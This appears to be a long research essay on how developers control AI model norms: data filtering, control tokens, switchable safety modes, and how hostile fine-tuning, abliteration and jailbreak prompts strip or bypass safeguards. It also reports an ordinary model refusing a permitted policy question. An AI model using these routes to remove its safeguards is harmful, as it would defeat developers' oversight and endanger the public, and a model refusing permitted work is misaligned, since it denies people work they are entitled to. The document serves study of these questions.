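After post-training, the advantage shrank from 36 points to 25. All four models went through the same fine-tuning and were then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI now did better than the unfiltered one, much like the 4chan model after correction. Picking one of two written options is also a crude test of a disposition, as Tice and colleagues acknowledge, but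 they note that their models were too weak for longer, more realistic tasks. Adding the documents lowered average scores across seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

Late additions worked almost as well as early ones. In one comparison, models that saw the good examples throughout pretraining had a misalignment rate of 13.2% after post-training. Models that saw them only in an extra billion tokens at the end, half of which were synthetic documents, had a rate of 15.2%. A developer can therefore revise this kind of norm with about 0.2% of the original training. Anyone who holds the weights can also use late training to make the model worse. Adding the documents about badly behaved AI late raised misalignment, and the increase survived post-training. Other language models wrote all of these documents, so an attacker would not need scarce expert material.

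A member of the team has said that they don't expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. A model trained without it would probably reason poorly about AI, and so be less useful for safety research and for advising policymakers and the public. Filtering would also remove most of what people have written about why an AI's action is right or wrong. A model that had never read about cheating on a training task, for instance, might still discover how to cheat and would have no context for judging it.

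The same researcher hopes for better results from a special token. A developer could leave all the discussion of AI in the data and give the model a separate identity, named by a new token that appears only in favorable contexts. The team tried this with a token that appeared only in positive fictional stories. Telling the model it was the character the token named reduced misalignment compared with the unfiltered model, but less than the synthetic documents did. The researcher thinks this is because the stories resembled novels and contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the character should behave as the synthetic documents did. If the method improves, it will have the same problem as control tokens, because someone who holds the weights could address the model by another name.

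### What slips through

A filter works only as well as the classifier behind it, and a developer may not discover its faults until the model is finished. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed

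(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

of the model's advantage over chance, with no significant loss on general knowledge, prose or code. This is a modest effect on a model that knew little to begin with, and the team did not test whether fine-tuning would reverse it.

Chen and colleagues' choice of classifier shows how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. They compared six methods on synthetic documents, and the most accurate was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried using it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. Models trained with this combined filter scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than models trained with no filter. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. They used the smaller classifier alone for their main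 results, but they found out it was the better filter only by pretraining models with each.

When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their labels, even a slight increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing everything that looks even slightly suspicious, but this also removes harmless knowledge. They also recall that GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English pages, learned some basic French from stray phrases in them. A larger model might learn a dangerous subject from similarly sparse text. In some fields no classifier may be good enough, and Anthropic warns that certain dual-use capabilities could be too entangled with general knowledge for either filtering or modules to separate.

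### Which mistakes a developer can correct

Repeating a pretraining run is expensive. Each run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialized AI chip. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald's team assumes, each run would cost about $80,000, for a model far smaller than the leading ones. A developer who wants several versions with different exclusions has to pay for several runs, which was one reason for developing GRAM.

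Some corrections, however, don't require a new training run. If the filter removed too much, such as harmless slang that a classifier mistook for abuse, the developer can train the finished model on the missing text, as an attacker would. The developer usually has the advantage of having kept that text. Rathi and Radford expect this retraining to be reasonably efficient for a developer, because most of the effect of filtering appears early in training. Active suppression like that in *DETER* would make the repair about twenty times longer, but the 2 million tokens required would still be trivial for a company that trains on billions.

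The developer of a closed service may not need to retrain a model to restore filtered knowledge. A filtered model can use information in its prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give trusted customers access to a database of dual-use research and withhold it from everyone else. This makes the filtered knowledge adjustable without putting it in the weights.

The opposite mistake, leaving hazardous text in, is much harder to correct. If the filter misses something, or experts later recognize a hazard in text that seemed harmless, the model has already learned it. The developer can suppress the knowledge with RMU or circuit breaking, but fine-tuning would easily undo that. Removing it properly means retraining from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the text. If the text appeared only late in training, the developer may have to repeat only the last phase,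 as with the strong and weak filters in *Deep Ignorance*, which differed only in the final 50 billion of 550 billion tokens. If the text was included from the start, the developer has to repeat the whole run, and copies that people have already downloaded will still contain the knowledge.

"Non-revisable" is therefore accurate only for what a filter failed to exclude, because both the developer and a weight holder can add back what it did exclude by training. For hazardous biology, the weight holder must first find or assemble good data. Data for a norm such as civility are widely available, and no experiment has yet shown that filtering makes the norm much harder to reverse.

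## Does a switch add risk if weight holders can retrain the model anyway?

How much risk a switch adds depends on what it controls and on how many people would otherwise be stopped by the work of retraining the model. Almost anyone who has a model's weights can train it to be abusive using free examples, so a developer might see little harm in releasing a model with a switch that only saves people that work.

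### How long safety training lasts after a download

The evidence that retraining works is strong. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey published in March 2026, a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning have consistently undone even the best safety training and unlearning methods. When outside researchers attack models designed to resist tampering, the best last only several hundred steps, though developers of such models often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more. The survey adds that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

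Developers of popular open-weight models seem to do little about hostile fine-tuning. The survey covered the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025. None of it mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with published tests of what such fine-tuning could achieve. Some developers may have done more than they reported.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) explains why such defenses tend to fail. The developer has to finish the defense before releasing the model, and the attacker can then choose how long to train. The paper reviews fifteen defenses and finds that each guards against a limited attacker, such as one who makes only small changes to the weights or trains only briefly, but nothing enforces those limits after release.

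They tested six of the defenses on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. In each run they just kept fine-tuning the model, and an automatic judge scored its answers to harmful requests from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully useful). The score rose between release and the end of fine-tuning in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. On one model, at the highest learning rate, the six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version finished at 0.528.

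One defense held up on one model, where the score never rose above 0.069. But the defended model was much less capable than the undefended one even before the attack, and a longer attack might still have broken the defense. In some other runs, the model became more harmful but less capable, which makes it less useful to an attacker.

Most people who want an unrestricted model don't have to train one, because others have already done so. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports finding 11,598 models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed. These averaged 15,461 downloads, or about 179 million in total, although far fewer people must have downloaded them.

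Copies also make these models hard to withdraw. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that other users repackage each newly modified model 2.4 times on average, in compressed formats that often run on ordinary computers. One account that had published 936 of these compressed versions has disappeared from Hugging Face, but other copies are still circulating.

For a norm such as civility, then, the realistic alternative to a model with a switch is a modified copy of a similar model, which a determined user can find with a search. Comparing the model with a switch to one that reliably refuses would be misleading.

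### What a switch saves

Still, making something easier can change how many people do it, even when it was already possible. Data from 10a Labs gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Until November 2025, removing a model's safeguards took some technical knowledge of how the network works. A free program then reduced the job to a single command. People published about 89 newly modified models a month in the 22 months before the program appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of accounts that had produced at least one grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

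The program probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new models in early 2026, so the rest would amount to about 155 a month, still well above the earlier average. Some of these may have come from the program even though their descriptions don't mention it. A language model did all the classifying, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments.

People can publish modified models without misusing them, and the evidence on use is more mixed. 10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects built on modified models. The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. But growth sped up months before the program appeared, when ready-made modified models were becoming easier to install. The team concludes that use depends more on how easily people can get a model running than on how many models exist.

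That finding supports both sides of the argument. A switch that comes with the official model is at least as easy to get as any modified copy, so it should attract some people who would not otherwise have bothered. But if people can already get a modified copy with one command, the switch saves them very little effort.

A switch trained in by the developer may also work more reliably than an amateur's later modification. 10a Labs cite a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj in which modified models complied with only 74.1% of unsafe requests. Lee and colleagues' inoculation token removed every refusal on their biology exam without lowering the score. The two tests are too different for a precise comparison.

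Crude removal can also change how a model behaves on tasks it would not refuse. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared how ordinary Gemma and Qwen models and versions altered to stop refusing bet on a market. The ordinary models never refused in 10,800 decisions, so any difference had to be a side effect of the alteration. The altered Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often. The alteration also made Gemma express less confidence and Qwen express more. These side effects might matter to someone who relies on the model for a long technical project, but they will not matter to someone who only wants insults.

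A developer's switch also comes with instructions that tell deployers what it does and how to set it, and anyone else can read them. Someone who downloads a stranger's modified model has to trust that the stranger changed nothing else. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that when many people modify and pass on a model, any one of them can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behavior. A built-in switch lets a cautious criminal avoid that risk by using the official release.

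### What a weight holder needs under each design

The work that a switch saves depends on how the developer would otherwise have handled the unwanted material:

| Design | What a weight holder needs to reverse it | How hard that is to get |
|---|---|---|
| Control token | The token | It comes with the model |
| Removable module, released | The setting that turns it on | It comes with the model |
| Removable module, withheld | The module file, or text to train a replacement | Depends on the developer's security and on the subject |
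| Norm added by fine-tuning | A small fine-tuning set, or someone else's modified copy | Cheap or free |
| Abuse filtered from the training data | Examples of abuse | Free |
| Hazardous knowledge filtered from the training data | A large collection of accurate specialist text | Unclear how much of an obstacle this is, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* |

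A switch can add more risk when the developer's other protections are stronger. Weight holders can easily get around almost every design for controlling civility, so adding a switch there changes little. Good filtering can make hazardous knowledge harder to restore, but if the developer then trains the model on the removed material behind a control token, a weight holder no longer has to find any of that material.

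Only the first person to retrain a filtered model has to overcome the obstacles in the table. If that person assembles the missing virology material and publishes the retrained model, everyone else can download it. A filter may therefore give less protection than tests of a single attacker suggest, since it takes only one person who can reverse it and is willing to share the result. It is unclear how often this happens. 10a Labs counted models that had stopped refusing, which doesn't show how many had regained filtered-out knowledge.

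### Estimating the added harm

The harm that a switch adds is roughly

added harm = N × h

Here N is the number of weight holders who would misuse the model with the switch but not without it, and h is the average harm each of them would do. N excludes people who would do the same harm anyway with a modified copy or a different model.

All the figures in the following table are invented:

| What the switch turns on | Would do harm with the switch | Would do it anyway | N | h | Added harm |
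|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive language | 2,000 | 1,950 | 50 | $100 | $5,000 |
| Hazardous knowledge that no other open-weight model has | 20 | 1 | 19 | $10 million | $190 million |
| The same knowledge, when a rival open-weight model also has it | 20 | 20 | 0 | $10 million | $0 |

In the first case, people with modified copies already do $195,000 of harm, and the switch raises the total by less than 3%. In the second case, few people want to misuse the model, but nearly all of them lack the data or skill to restore the knowledge themselves. The $10 million could represent a one-in-a-thousand chance that a person causes a $10 billion disaster. In the third case, each person is just as dangerous, but the switch adds no harm because they can use the rival model.

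The formula leaves out people who would do harm either way but could do more with a better tool. Suppose the switch works better than the modified copies, and each of the 1,950 abusers does 10% more harm as a result. That adds 1,950 × $10 = $19,500, almost four times the harm from the 50 newcomers. So a switch can add risk even if it attracts nobody new, although the total here is still modest.

For hazardous knowledge, the answer depends on N, the small number of people who could not manage without the switch. If 15 of the 20 could manage without it, N would fall from 19 to 5 and the added harm from $190 million to $50 million. Researchers have not measured N for any real model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear even how much risk open-weight models as a whole add beyond that from closed models.

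The added risk also depends on who holds the weights. A popular open-weight model reaches many people who have never trained a model, and a switch may let them make changes they couldn't make by retraining. A closed model's weights would reach only people who stole them, at least at first. A group able to steal the weights could probably fine-tune the model too, so a switch for a norm would save it little effort. A switch for knowledge the model otherwise lacks could still be valuable to it.

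N can also change after the release. The second row of the table applies when a developer publishes the first open-weight model with some dangerous ability, and the third row applies once a rival publishes an equally capable model. A switch therefore adds the most risk in models that are more capable than other open models. Waiting to release until others have caught up would reduce the risk from the switch, but even if every developer reasoned this way, the first to release would still determine the level of danger for everyone.

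The argument that people can retrain the model anyway is therefore fairly convincing for switches that control ordinary norms, but weak for a switch that unlocks knowledge people could not easily get elsewhere. The added risk also depends on what the token unlocks. In the toxicity trial, the bad mode was close to an ordinary web-trained model, so it would add almost no risk.

### What researchers and other developers gain

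The harm has to be weighed against the benefits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists safety research and the decentralization of power among the advantages of open weights in general. A switch could make some safety research easier. To study how a network produces abuse, researchers could run the same weights on the same prompt in both modes and compare the activations. With two separately trained models, they would have to work out which differences were related to abuse.

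*How to Control an LLM's Behavior* (Dearnaley, 2023), a forum post about the toxicity trial, proposes extending the trial's good and bad tokens to many kinds of behavior, such as deceit, anger and sexual content. In the discussion below the post, Dearnaley adds that reliably producing a particular kind of misbehavior can help researchers test other safety measures, as long as they keep the model contained. For instance, a company could generate deceptive answers to check whether its monitoring software catches them.

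Other developers could also use the switch to correct a norm. If a classifier had marked harmless slang as abusive, a company that knows the slang could generate examples in the bad mode, pick out the harmless ones and fine-tune the good mode on them. It wouldn't need the original training data, which few developers publish.

Dearnaley also suggests that switches could reduce demand for models with looser or different norms. If one model could be prim in an office, explicit in adult fiction, and able to change its political viewpoint or tone, people would have less reason to look for another. Dearnaley thinks this would make AI easier to govern, but gives no evidence for the effect on demand.

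There is real demand for unrestricted models. 10a Labs describe a company that paid an independent developer to make one, and other people then published 73 repackaged copies of it. Of the 1,643 software projects in their sample, 37% were general chatbots, 16% processed documents and about 6% were for sexual roleplay or stories. Many of the people behind these projects may only want adult content or fewer needless refusals, and a narrow switch could give them that. Since they tend to choose whatever is easiest to install, an official permissive mode might well draw them away from models with all safeguards removed.

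But the team classified 25% of the projects as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and for writing malware. A narrow switch wouldn't satisfy the people behind those projects, while a broad one would give them what they want in a better model than they have now. The argument about demand therefore supports switches for contested but mostly legal uses, and not for serious crime.

Dearnaley makes a similar distinction. When a reader raised the possibility of leaked weights, Dearnaley agreed that it would seem unwise to publish a model with a token for criminality. Dearnaley suggested training a second model to imitate the first with that token permanently off, and publishing only the second, which would be worse at writing crime fiction. Dearnaley doesn't report testing this, but it would avoid the main weakness of deleting a token, because the published model would learn from the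 first model's output with the token off and wouldn't start from its weights.

### Legal responsibility for turning on a switch

If someone turns on a switch and the model then causes harm, it may be unclear who is responsible for the model in that state. The European Union's AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. For example, the provider must document the model and publish a summary of its training data. If the model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

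Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

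Hardly any attack described so far would come close to the threshold. For a model of fixed size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If a model was trained on 550 billion tokens, the threshold would be about 183 billion. The longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million, less than 0.2% of the threshold. Turning on a control token or a released module uses no training compute.

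By this test, a person who turns on a switch does not become the model's provider, so the duties stay with the original developer. The European Commission's reasoning supports that result. It holds large-scale modifiers responsible partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how their changes will affect systemic risk. A developer who trained both modes can foresee what the switch does, and so has little excuse for assessing only the safer mode.

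The general rule is less clear than the indicator. A token that unlocks hazardous answers could greatly change systemic risk without any training, so a regulator might argue that using it is a significant change. The developer of a rival model could reply that nothing has changed, because the released model contained both modes from the start. The second reading seems more natural for a switch that the released model's developer built and documented.

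Neither reading is settled law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, with the one-third threshold as the test. It also says that the guidelines are not binding, that each case needs its own assessment, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines describe how the Commission intends to enforce the rules, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The guidelines also say that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and that the approach may change.

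Someone who doesn't have the provider's duties can still have others. A company that builds the model into a product may be the provider of that product, which the Act treats separately as an AI system. The guidelines cover only the AI Act, so other laws may still apply to a person who uses the bad mode to harass someone.

The developer can add its own restrictions to the model's license. The European Commission accepts that an open-source license may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. A developer could therefore forbid dangerous uses of a hazardous mode and still call the license open source. Enforcing the ban would be difficult, because people can run a downloaded model without the developer seeing how they use it.

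## Can a switch serve deployers with different norms?

A company with a children's reading tutor wants a model that avoids sexual content, while a service for romance writers needs one that can write a love scene. A hospital wants exact drug doses for its pharmacists. The owner of a general chatbot can't tell whether a user is a pharmacist or someone planning an overdose, and so may prefer more cautious answers. All four could share one model if each could adjust the model's norms, and the developer would pay for pretraining only once.

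Countries differ too. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, give the example of alcohol, which adults can legally drink in most Western countries but which many other countries strictly prohibit. Let Pᵢ be everything that country i prohibits a model from producing. A model with one set of norms for n countries has to refuse the whole of

P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ

so each country's users also live with every other country's prohibitions. With a switch, the fixed norms need to cover only what all the countries prohibit,

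P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

and each country's setting adds the rest. A switch could also handle direct conflicts, where one country requires a statement that another forbids. No single set of norms can satisfy both.

### Two national policies in one model

In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) at Qiyuan Tech in Beijing built a model of this kind. They added the switch by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show how well a switch built in during pretraining would work.

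The model has three modes. In positive mode it gives lawful, constructive answers, and in refusing mode it declines risky requests. In unfiltered mode it ignores safety rules, so that a company can use it to attack and test its own systems. A control token selects the mode. Each token is a random string that the provider's software puts in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation and that users normally don't see.

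Qwen3-8B generated its own training answers. For each question, the team gave the model a written safety policy and asked for three answers, one per mode. They used 10,977 English questions with a US-style policy, which has 14 risk categories and guidance on what to allow in each. For 16,521 Chinese questions, they used the risk categories of an official Chinese standard, the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, without detailed guidance. They trained the multi-policy model on both sets, with an extra token to identify the policy.

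An automatic classifier gave each test answer 0 points if it was unsafe, 50 if it was a refusal and 100 if it was both safe and constructive. These are the average scores on five English and four Chinese test sets:

| Model and setting | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 78.29 | 73.66 |
| Multi-policy model, positive and policy tokens | 97.45 | 95.13 |
| Multi-policy model, random string as the token | 90.83 | 88.27 |
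| Multi-policy model, no system prompt | 93.97 | 91.51 |

Models trained on only one of the policies scored 97.55 in English and 95.03 in Chinese, so combining the two cost almost nothing.

The last two rows matter to a deployer whose software might drop or garble the token. An unsafe answer loses all 100 points, so with a random string at most about 9% of the English answers were unsafe. Si and colleagues attribute this safety to behavior the model inherited from Qwen3-8B. But the new model scored well above Qwen3-8B even with no system prompt, so the fine-tuning must also have made the default safer.

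The team tested the modes on a version of the model trained only in English. In refusing mode, it refused 88.6% of requests and gave no unsafe answers. In unfiltered mode, 67.8% of its responses were unsafe. That average includes many harmless questions, which the model mostly answered normally. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, 87% of its responses were unsafe.

The multi-policy scores show that one model can learn two policies. They are weaker evidence that a token can switch between them, because the questions about US policy were in English and those about Chinese policy were in Chinese. The model could have picked the policy from the language and ignored the token. Si and colleagues report no trial that puts the same question to the model under each policy token, and a company running an English-language service in Shanghai would need that result.

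### When the deployer runs the model

In this design, the unfiltered mode is safe only while its string stays secret. The provider's servers insert the strings, and customers never see them. But a deployer that runs the model on its own machines writes its own system prompt, so it needs to know a mode's string to use that mode. The developer could share the other two strings and withhold the one for the unfiltered mode. The unfiltered behavior would still be in the weights, though, and experiments on password-locked models suggest that a little fine-tuning would bring it out.

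Si and colleagues withheld the multi-policy model because of its unfiltered mode. They instead released TinyR1-Safety-8B, a variant without that mode but with a new permissive mode for general assistance. On six sets of risky requests, 96.7% of the variant's answers were safe in positive mode and 62.4% in permissive mode, compared with 70.8% for Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from. Anyone who downloads the variant can therefore select a mode that is less safe, on this measure, than Qwen3-8B.

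A switch in a downloaded model still works for a deployer who wants what it offers. The tutoring company would choose a strict mode and have no reason to change it, and its pupils can't edit the system prompt. But the switch can't make an unwilling deployer follow a norm. A company could select another country's policy, and neither the developer nor the local regulator would find out without testing the service.

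### A policy in plain language

With control tokens, the developer decides which modes exist, and a deployer that needs something between two of them has to wait for more training. Zhang and colleagues let the deployer describe in ordinary language what it wants. One of their test policies, for a video game studio, allows slurs, threats and bloody battle scenes but not severed limbs, a combination that a developer is unlikely to have made a token for.

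They intend the method for a closed service, and it works in three steps:

1. Someone with authority at the deployer, such as a safety expert, writes the policy.
2. The provider reviews it and changes it if necessary.
3. The provider puts the approved text in the system prompt and gives the deployer an interface to the model with that text fixed in place.

Ordinary models follow such policies badly. The team gave a standard Llama 3.1-8B model a public prosecutor's office policy that allowed discussion of bias in how criminals choose their victims. The model declined to answer when asked why the targets in a case might all be male college students of color.

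The team therefore trained models on a large variety of policies. They sorted risky content into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violations. Each policy permitted some categories and prohibited the others, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and ten different wordings brought the total to 2,560. They then scored possible answers by

error = 0.1a + 3d + r

where a is the number of permitted risk categories that appear in the answer, d is the number of prohibited ones, and r is 1 if the answer fails to address the question and 0 otherwise. The model learned to prefer answers with lower errors.

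Suppose a policy permits content about financial crime but not privacy violations, and someone asks how to steal an identity. A full answer involves both, so its error is 0.1 for financial crime plus 3 for privacy violations, or 3.1. A refusal has an error of 1, so the model should refuse. If the policy permitted both, a full answer would have an error of 0.2, so the model should answer.

In a test with five realistic policies and 40 requests for each, 77.0% of the trained model's answers were helpful and within the policy, while 8.0% were helpful but broke it. For the best comparable model without this training, 64.0% of answers were helpful and within the policy and 19.0% broke it, even though that model checked its own answers and withheld those it judged unsafe. One person graded all the answers.

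A fiction service might accept an 8% failure rate on difficult requests, but a children's tutor would need another safeguard. On a larger automated test, having the trained model check its own answers cut violations from 5.2% to 3.0%, but it also cut the share of helpful, permitted answers from 52.0% to 45.5%.

A plain-language policy is easier to review than a random string because people can read it. But users may try to override it with their own instructions or trick the model into revealing it. Zhang and colleagues also note that such a policy covers only norms that someone can put into words, and many social norms are implicit.

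In another of their examples, a policy for a book publisher in "the Arab and Islamic regions" ruled out alcoholic drinks. When asked for a story about someone opening a bar, the trained model had its heroine serve juice, coffee and tea, and said that alcohol is prohibited in those regions. Bars operate legally in Lebanon and Morocco, among other places. The model followed the publisher's rule, but it also presented the rule as a prohibition that applied to hundreds of millions of people who had no part in writing it.

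### Layers of permission

Large closed services already combine fixed and adjustable norms. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec, and published the current version in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. As Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarizes the arrangement, OpenAI sets the outer limits, the companies that build on its models direct their applications within those limits, and users steer the model within both. (OpenAI calls these companies developers. Here they count as deployers.)

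Every rule in OpenAI's Model Spec has a level of authority. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two examples. If a user asks for help making a bomb, a hard rule applies that neither the user nor the deployer can lift. If a user asks the model to roast them, the request generally overrides the rule against abuse, which is only a default. So OpenAI leaves the norm about abusive language at least partly to the user it is aimed at.

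Some defaults are firmer than others. The model can adapt its tone to the context, but should depart from objectivity only when explicitly instructed. Users under 18 get additional safeguards, which would cover part of what the children's tutor needs.

Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for its Claude models, also combines a few absolute constraints with behavior that deployers and users can adjust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Deployers can probably predict a model's behavior more easily when it follows written rules, but a model that uses judgment may do better in situations no rule covers.

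Both documents describe behavior that the company tries to train into its models. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match the Model Spec. The layers also depend on the company's software to mark which instructions come from the company, the deployer and the user. Someone running such a model on their own machines could write instructions at any of those levels.

### Who should set the norms?

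Pluralists want norms to be set close to the people who live with them. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single standard ignores differences between cultures and occupations. A trainer who teaches staff to recognize harassment, for example, has to discuss discriminatory language that a standard model may refuse to produce. This argument is persuasive for profanity, fictional violence and alcohol, where communities disagree and mistakes do limited harm.

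However, their method gives the choice to organizations. The game studio's safety expert writes the policy, and users get whatever the studio and the provider agreed on. A thorough pluralist might prefer to let the individual decide, as in the roast example, but that wouldn't suit the reading tutor, whose user is a child.

Others want a fixed set of norms that no deployer can change, with the rest adjustable. OpenAI argues for keeping the fixed set small. It expects AI to become basic infrastructure, so it tries to limit intellectual freedom only where it considers a rule necessary for the whole range of deployers and users.

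In *Beyond Static Alignment*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) built such a floor into PACT, another version of Qwen3-8B. Their earlier model applied one mode to every topic, but a medical chatbot should discuss pharmacology freely and still refuse to help make weapons. PACT first checks a request against 18 fixed categories of serious risk, such as child exploitation and chemical threats, plus a catch-all category. If any of these fits, the model refuses or steers the conversation elsewhere. Otherwise it applies the deployer's policy, which marks each of its own categories as comply, redirect or refuse.

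PACT's adjustable part worked well on five categories absent from training, including gambling and mild violence. On requests that the deployer's policy allowed, PACT scored 0.885 on a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards helpful answers and penalizes unsafe ones, while the next best model scored 0.541. Much of PACT's control came from writing out its classification before answering. Without that step, its average score across allowed and redirected requests fell from 0.557 to 0.234.

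Critics of adjustable norms worry about who controls the switch, since it's usually someone other than the user. PACT's adjustable categories include political discussion, political satire and religious expression, and a deployer can set any of them to "refuse". OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but that promise doesn't cover other companies' products. According to Infobae, deployers as well as users can explicitly ask the model to adopt a particular perspective. Someone using a deployer's service may have no way of knowing that the deployer has done this.

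A state could use the same mechanism. Chinese rules on generative AI restrict political content as well as violence and fraud, so a token for Chinese policy can include political restrictions. Once developers have built policy tokens for one government, others can ask for their own, which would take little extra work. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that societies' norms can conflict and that someone has to decide whose values come first.

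Pluralists can reply that a developer who releases a model without a switch also imposes its own norms on users. A government that wants a censored model can already have a local company fine-tune an open-weight one. The switch makes this cheaper and easier.

However, a fixed floor only limits what deployers can make the model say, so it doesn't address the critics' fear that deployers could block useful answers. Protecting users from that requires limits on what deployers can block, such as a rule that the model must disclose when a policy prevents it from answering. Deployers could also be required to publish their policies. This would be easy with the plain-language method, because the text already exists, but users couldn't learn what a policy is from a random string.

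### Filtering below, switches above

Training alone does not make a floor fully reliable. On WildJailbreak, a set of requests disguised to get past safeguards, 12.4% of PACT's answers were unsafe, compared with 68.8% of the original model's. That is a large improvement, but the rate is still high for norms that the team calls immutable. In another test, requests triggered the floor even though the deployer's policy allowed their subject. PACT's answers were safe 99.4% of the time on the team's own questions and 83.3% on those from Zhang and colleagues, although the second figure probably rests on very few questions. Neither test involved changing the weights. Because PACT's floor comes from fine-tuning, a deployer who runs the model could probably remove it with more fine-tuning.

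A developer could instead filter the most dangerous material out of the pretraining data and add switches for everything else. None of the experiments described so far tested that combination, but they give some idea of how it would work.

Filtering and a switch are compatible as long as the switch's training data doesn't put the filtered material back. Token Inoculation would do that, because it teaches the model hazardous answers and ties them to a token. Si and colleagues used answers the model wrote itself, which should be safer because a model that never learned advanced virology can't write accurate virology for its own unfiltered mode. A deployer who turned that mode on would get abuse and reckless advice, but would still have to supply the missing science.

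Filtering could support only part of a floor like PACT's. Of the 18 categories, the biological, chemical and nuclear threats depend most on specialist knowledge that a filter might remove. Sabotage of computer systems is harder to filter out, because models learn a lot about security from ordinary code. Most of the others, including fraud, stalking and incitement against ethnic groups, require little knowledge beyond what a fluent model already has, and filtering has done little so far to secure norms of that kind. Filtering would therefore cover some of the worst possible disasters, but the rest of the floor would still rely on training that anyone who holds the weights can undo.

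The combination also affects the four deployers unequally. The tutor, the fiction service and the general chatbot would lose little if a collection of virology papers were filtered out of the training data. The hospital might need some of that material for its infectious-disease specialists, and no setting would restore it. The provider could give the hospital a withheld module or a private database, but either would then need guarding. Hospitals use drug doses every day, so those should stay in the training data, with a switch to control who gets them.

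The developer currently decides what belongs in the floor of fixed categories, often informally. The PACT team used two chatbots, ChatGPT and Doubao, to help define both the fixed and the adjustable categories. The fixed list includes a catch-all for ambiguous and borderline requests, so the floor can extend into areas that deployers are supposed to control. The team acknowledges that the boundary between fixed and adjustable categories is sometimes unclear.

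OpenAI has a more elaborate process for changing its Model Spec. Any employee can propose a change, representatives of several departments approve the final version, and the company collects public comments. OpenAI can still change the document at its discretion. Mowshowitz points out that the October update moved a rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the fixed level to one that users can override. A floor set by filtering the pretraining data is less flexible, because raising it could mean repeating the pretraining.

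A developer might try to avoid choosing the floor by limiting it to what every country prohibits, but that would give each government a veto. If one country permits incitement against a minority, the floor won't cover it. Biological and chemical weapons are a more promising starting point, because nearly every state has joined the treaties that ban them. Even then, someone would have to translate a ban on weapons into a list of papers that a model shouldn't read, and the treaties contain no guidance on that.

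## What are the risks of leaving the switch with the developer alone?

A developer that runs its model only as a closed service can decide which norms apply to each customer. It gives the public a restricted version and approved users a less restricted one. Because the developer keeps the weights and any control tokens and modules, nobody outside the company can reverse a norm by editing the model. The remaining risks come from the company's own staff, from thieves, and from anyone powerful enough to make the company change its decisions about the norms.

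### One model under two names

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it. Organizations that want Mythos must apply to one of two verification programs, one for cybersecurity and one for life sciences.

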